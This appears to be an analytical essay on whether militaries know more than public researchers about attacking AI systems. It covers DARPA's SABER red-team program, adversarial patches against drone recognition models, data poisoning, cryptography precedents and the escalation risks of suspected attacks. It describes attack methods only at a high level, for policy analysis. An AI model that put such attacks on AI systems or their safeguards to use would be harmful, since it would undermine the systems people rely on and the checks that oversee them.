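DARPA's public statements from 2025 are the best evidence that the Pentagon had no lead over the public literature. DARPA said that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown." According to its slides for bidders, the Pentagon had no testing ground where a red team could combine physical, digital and cyber attacks on AI. It also lacked adequate tools, worked-out procedures, and proper guidelines for certifying such teams.

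The intended users of SABER's results also suggest that the US military lacks a secret toolkit for attacking AI. DARPA named the Pentagon's operational testing office, an Army office that plays the enemy in tests, and US Cyber Command as organizations that might take over the results. These are among the offices one would expect to have such a toolkit if it existed, though they could have a modest one and still want something better.

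There are reasons to be cautious about these statements. DARPA was justifying a new program, so it had a reason to emphasize gaps, and its staff couldn't have revealed a classified capability on slides approved for public release. The wording also varies. An early notice, reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence (AI)*, mentions "no known reported ecosystem" for assessing deployed military AI, so an unreported one could exist. The DARPA solicitation that followed says only that there is no "well-developed capability," which doesn't rule out a crude one. The slides say that no such assessment exists at all.

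All three versions concern tests of American systems. They reveal nothing about American operations against foreign AI, or about what China has tried.

The former CIA official who wrote for The Cipher Brief gives a different impression, and reports having "witnessed firsthand how adversarial AI operations are reshaping the threat landscape." But the article's military example, a drone that mistakes enemy vehicles for civilian infrastructure, is imaginary, and its face-recognition example comes from published research. The official may know of secret cases and be unable to describe them, but readers can't give much weight to cases they can't see.

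DARPA's plans are better evidence than its claims. Its baseline experiments use only existing tools, and it told bidders to expect to bring little or no new capability to them. It then allowed two years to build the basics. If DARPA had access to a mature secret capability, it would probably have started from that. But the government restricts some secret programs to a short list of people, so DARPA's staff might not have known about such a capability.

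Any military lead in field performance is therefore more likely to come from SABER than to predate it. Civilian researchers have nothing comparable to its exercises, and because DARPA must approve each paper, the public literature could fall behind on field performance.

### General methods

A secret lead in methods would matter most, since a new method could threaten many systems at once. But the public field is so large that a broad lead is unlikely. At the same assumed cost of $100,000 to $200,000 a paper, the field's roughly 3,000 papers a year cost $300 million to $600 million. A secret program with ten times GARD's budget, or about $100 million a year, would spend only a sixth to a third as much.

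Funding alone doesn't determine who knows more, because a secret program could concentrate on problems that few civilians study, such as thermal cameras or jamming. But Chinese universities openly publish attacks on radar recognition, so even problems of mostly military interest can have a public literature.

DARPA relied on public work. Its first notice cites the four preprints, and its slides cite a 2017 preprint on fooling image classifiers with physical objects. The slides also link to ART, the library that IBM started, and Counterfit, a public testing tool from Microsoft, to illustrate the shortage of tools. Early in 2025, DARPA also asked outsiders to describe techniques and tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems. It told SABER's bidders that this request would inform its staff about "the space of existing tools."

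That request is weaker evidence than it first appears, because DARPA also accepted classified responses. It evidently thought somebody might have something classified to report.

Militaries may also have had little reason to look for new methods. Zhang and colleagues concluded that many published attacks require too much knowledge of the target to be practical, and that there are well-tried ways of hiding things without adversarial machine learning. Kunertova argues that military AI "does not generate new vulnerabilities in kind." If she is right, the public literature already covers the kinds of weakness that matter, even if it doesn't cover the particular systems. But her judgment is about a wide range of technology, and it could be wrong about a narrow, unpublished attack.

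### Techniques above Secret

The most suggestive evidence that militaries have a secret lead is an exchange between DARPA and a bidder. The bidder asked whether SABER would cover techniques classified above Secret. DARPA said it would not, but added that "one's experience in those techniques is important to highlight in a proposal." In reply to another question, it said a proposal could be classified above Secret if the bidder wanted to describe earlier work at that level.

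The solicitation specifically allows proposals to include earlier work involving sensitive compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, or special access programs, which the government limits to people on an approved list. DARPA evidently thought some bidders had done relevant work under those restrictions.

A company with highly classified experience has not necessarily invented new attacks on AI. DARPA's SABER program also uses hacking and electronic warfare, and governments have classified work on both for decades. A company might have highly classified experience of breaking into a drone's radio link but no unusual knowledge of machine learning. DARPA would want to hear about that experience because its red team has to reach a model before tampering with it.

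The secret may also lie in the target, as when a contractor tests an ordinary published patch against a classified sensor.

The solicitation's handling rules are routine, too. DARPA's *Classified Submission Requirements, Instructions and Procedures*, written for an unrelated call in 2026, contains nearly identical instructions for handling material from both restricted categories. The two replies to bidders, however, were specific to SABER. At most, the evidence shows that somebody had done highly classified work on at least one of the several skills that SABER needs.

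### The precedent of cryptography

People who suspect that militaries have a secret lead in AI can point to two well-documented cases in cryptography in which governments knew important things years before the public did.

The first concerns public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching private key can read it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had shown in an internal report of January 1970 that it was possible, according to the reference list reproduced by Safari Books Online. His colleague Clifford Cocks described a practical scheme in November 1973. Schneier explains in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that this was essentially RSA, which three MIT researchers made public in 1977. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, followed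 in 1974 with a method very close to Diffie and Hellman's. GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Schneier reports that experts accept GCHQ's claims.

The second concerns differential cryptanalysis, an attack on ciphers such as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed and the US government adopted in the 1970s. DES scrambles each block of a message in 16 rounds. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences occur more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key.

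In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and could break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. The full cipher had been built to resist the attack. Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, explained some of the safeguards in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* and calculated that the attack would need more than a thousand terabytes of chosen messages.

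Don Coppersmith told Eli Biham and Adi Shamir that his IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974. They added a note about this to their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, shortly before it went to the publisher. According to an encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, a digital library, the journalist Steven Levy reported that the NSA asked IBM to keep the method secret. Coppersmith said it was kept secret because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it might harm national security.

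| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| The scheme now called RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Three MIT researchers, 1977 | About 4 years |
| The Diffie-Hellman key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

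Early knowledge didn't always bring early benefits. In December 1977, nearly eight years after his first report, Ellis wrote in a GCHQ document that public-key encryption was still "being considered for possible applications," according to an answer on Cryptography Stack Exchange. By then the idea was public and outsiders could work on it. O'Reilly's textbook concludes that the intelligence agencies' secrecy worked against the inventors.

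### Does the precedent apply to AI?

In the early 1970s, intelligence agencies employed a large share of the people who knew advanced cryptography, and few universities taught it. In machine learning, by contrast, companies and universities in many countries employ most of the specialists and publish a great deal.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose each outside research group has a 1% chance every year of discovering a given method. With five groups, the average wait for the first discovery is

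1 ÷ (5 × 0.01) = 20 years.

If 500 research groups each have a 1% chance per year of finding a given method, the expected wait until one of them finds it is 1 ÷ (500 × 0.01) = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. These numbers are invented, and real groups copy each other's ideas, so they don't search independently. But the estimate suggests that a secret method of general interest wouldn't stay ahead of public research for long. Two groups found an efficient way to compute adversarial examples in the same year, which is consistent with this.

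The model predicts a longer lag for problems that need secret equipment. If only five groups in the world can test attacks on a particular kind of military sensor, the lag could be as long as it was for differential cryptanalysis. Even then, the secret would probably concern only a narrow set of systems.

The precedent does apply in that governments can still keep secrets. It is also biased, though not in favor of either side of the argument. Historians can measure only the lags that ended, so the table omits secrets that nobody has rediscovered or disclosed. It also omits all the secret research that led nowhere or that outsiders had already beaten.

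The field is also too young for the absence of disclosures to mean much. Research on fooling deep neural networks dates from about 2013. A method that an agency discovered that year and kept secret for 16 years would become public in 2029. GCHQ waited 27 years after Ellis's report to disclose his work, and the same delay would keep the method secret until 2040.

One sign of IBM's secret was visible before anyone confirmed it. Outsiders had long suspected that the lookup tables in DES, called S-boxes, contained a hidden weakness. After 1990, researchers could see that the tables resisted differential cryptanalysis much better than random ones would have, so the designers had protected the cipher against an attack that nobody had yet published. A similar sign in AI would be an official requirement for a defense that serves no purpose against any publicly known attack. The NSA's public advice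 on AI security includes no such requirement.

### What AI companies know

Companies keep secrets too, as IBM did in the DES case. An AI company probably knows more than any military about attacks on its own language models, because it has the weights, can test a model before release, and can see what millions of users try. Militaries and their contractors are better placed to know about attacks on battlefield recognition models, which few other people can examine.

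The public record lacks useful details. Souly and colleagues withheld their riskier poisoning code and data in 2025, and the US testing center CAISI announced in May 2026 that developers often gave it models with weakened safeguards, which outsiders rarely see. Neither example shows that a company has discovered an entirely new kind of attack.

A company that can't fix a weakness has the same reason to keep quiet as an army with a vulnerable vehicle, and it also risks losing customers to a rival if the news gets out.

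Even a company that wanted to be open would have trouble reporting what it knows in a useful form. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, call for clear standards for classifying AI-specific weaknesses and fitting them into the systems that already track software flaws. Without such standards, nobody can count the known weaknesses that remain unpublished or work out who found them first.

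The Pentagon has started to depend on this company knowledge. According to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), military and industry sources said that the interface of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for sorting battlefield data, relies on Anthropic's Claude. Operators use it to query the data in plain English. They continued to do so even after the defense secretary called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, following a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon and Anthropic trust each other less, each may share less of what it knows about the model's weaknesses.

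### What a military lead would mean for AI safety

SABER's secrets would probably matter little to most AI safety researchers, who now work largely on language models. DARPA told bidders that it was testing discriminative AI, meaning models that recognize or classify what a sensor picks up, and that language models were out of scope. It also told them to assume that the drones carry small discriminative models. An attack on such a model, such as a patch that slows a ground vehicle, is of little use for testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime.

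The attackers' methods overlap somewhat. DARPA expected that experience in attacking language models might partly transfer to SABER, and skills could presumably transfer back. The data on access would also interest safety researchers, who have to judge how much keeping its weights private protects a company. But a ratio measured on a vehicle's cameras would be weak evidence about a chatbot.

Classified work on language models is the better reason for concern. Government testers can already examine these models in classified settings, and the military has growing reasons to study how they fail. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (October 2026) reported that the command was assigning AI agents to defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that people still check all the agents' work and retrain the agents when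 necessary.

Those checks will produce a record of real failures, some perhaps caused by opponents. Little of that record is likely to become public, because the failures happen on military networks. Militaries could therefore gain a lead over civilian researchers by seeing more attacks, even if nobody invents a new method.

If governments know better attacks on language models, safety researchers could overestimate how well safeguards work. Suppose a company tries every published attack on a new model and 2% of attempts succeed. Someone with an unpublished method might succeed 40% of the time against the same model, and the company's tests would not reveal it. Developers can respond by treating the measured success rate as a minimum and letting testers invent their own attacks. An unpublished method would do the most lasting harm if anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer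 can't recall the copies.

### How suspicion affects states

States have to act on what they think their opponents can do. In a paper on deterrence, RAND (2020) argued that planners must consider both actual AI capabilities and the perceived potential of capabilities "whether they exist or not." A false belief in a secret lead could therefore change what a government does.

RAND Europe worked through five scenarios for the British Foreign Office in *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* (2026). It found that even the perception that a country's AI is vulnerable could weaken the country's credibility with adversaries and allies. It also warned that a state may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, or to identify who was responsible.

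The effect of suspicion on such a judgment can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose a surveillance system fails on 5% of missions for ordinary reasons and on 50% of missions when someone attacks it. It has just failed. If its operators had thought there was a 1% chance of an attack on that mission, the chance that an attack caused the failure conditions is

(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 9%.

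If the operators believed that the opponent had a secret method and put the chance of an attack at 10% beforehand, the same formula would give 53%. They would then think an attack more likely than not, even though the failure is identical in both cases.

The stakes are highest where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communication systems. RAND warns in its summary that an attack on the conventional side could then accidentally hit nuclear systems and cause escalation. It also suggests that attackers may have the advantage over defenders when AI is the target, and that widely available tools will let non-state groups carry out such attacks, making it even harder to know whom to blame.

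The researchers recommend that governments share information about threats and incidents with allies, investigate serious incidents, keep fallback systems, and agree with opponents on red lines and channels of communication. These are sensible precautions whether or not anyone has a secret lead. The findings come from scenarios the researchers constructed, so they show how a crisis could go wrong but not how likely that is.

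A government can't easily relieve an opponent's suspicion because it can't prove that it has no secret methods. It could reduce some of the uncertainty by publishing how often its own AI fails without any attack. An opponent would learn something useful about the system's reliability, but neutral observers would have a baseline for judging the next failure.

### What would settle the question

Several observations would provide much better evidence than anything now public:

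- **A dated internal document.** GCHQ's reports proved its priority because they had dates. A declassified report that describes an attack on AI years before the first public paper would prove a lead in methods, at least for that attack.
- **An unexplained defense.** If a government standard required protection against something no researcher had described, and a public paper later revealed the attack, the standard would play the same role as IBM's S-boxes.
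- **A joint contest on one model.** Cleared specialists and outside researchers could attack the same language model for the same length of time, then publish only the success rates. A large gap in favor of the cleared team would suggest a lead in methods, provided both teams had the same access and computing power.
- **SABER's results without the vehicle's details.** DARPA could publish how much performance remained under attack in month one, which would show what existing tools could do in the field.
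- **Captured equipment.** Patterns, emitters or software recovered in a war could show that an army was using an attack that the literature doesn't explain. Investigators would have to rule out ordinary camouflage and jamming first.
- **A common catalog of weaknesses.** If companies and agencies recorded when they found each flaw, and released the dates once the flaw was fixed or public, researchers could measure the lag directly.

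Showing that militaries have no secret attacks would be harder. If teams with security clearances entered several such contests and did no better than outsiders, a broad military lead in methods would look very unlikely, but a government could still have kept its best attack out of the contests.
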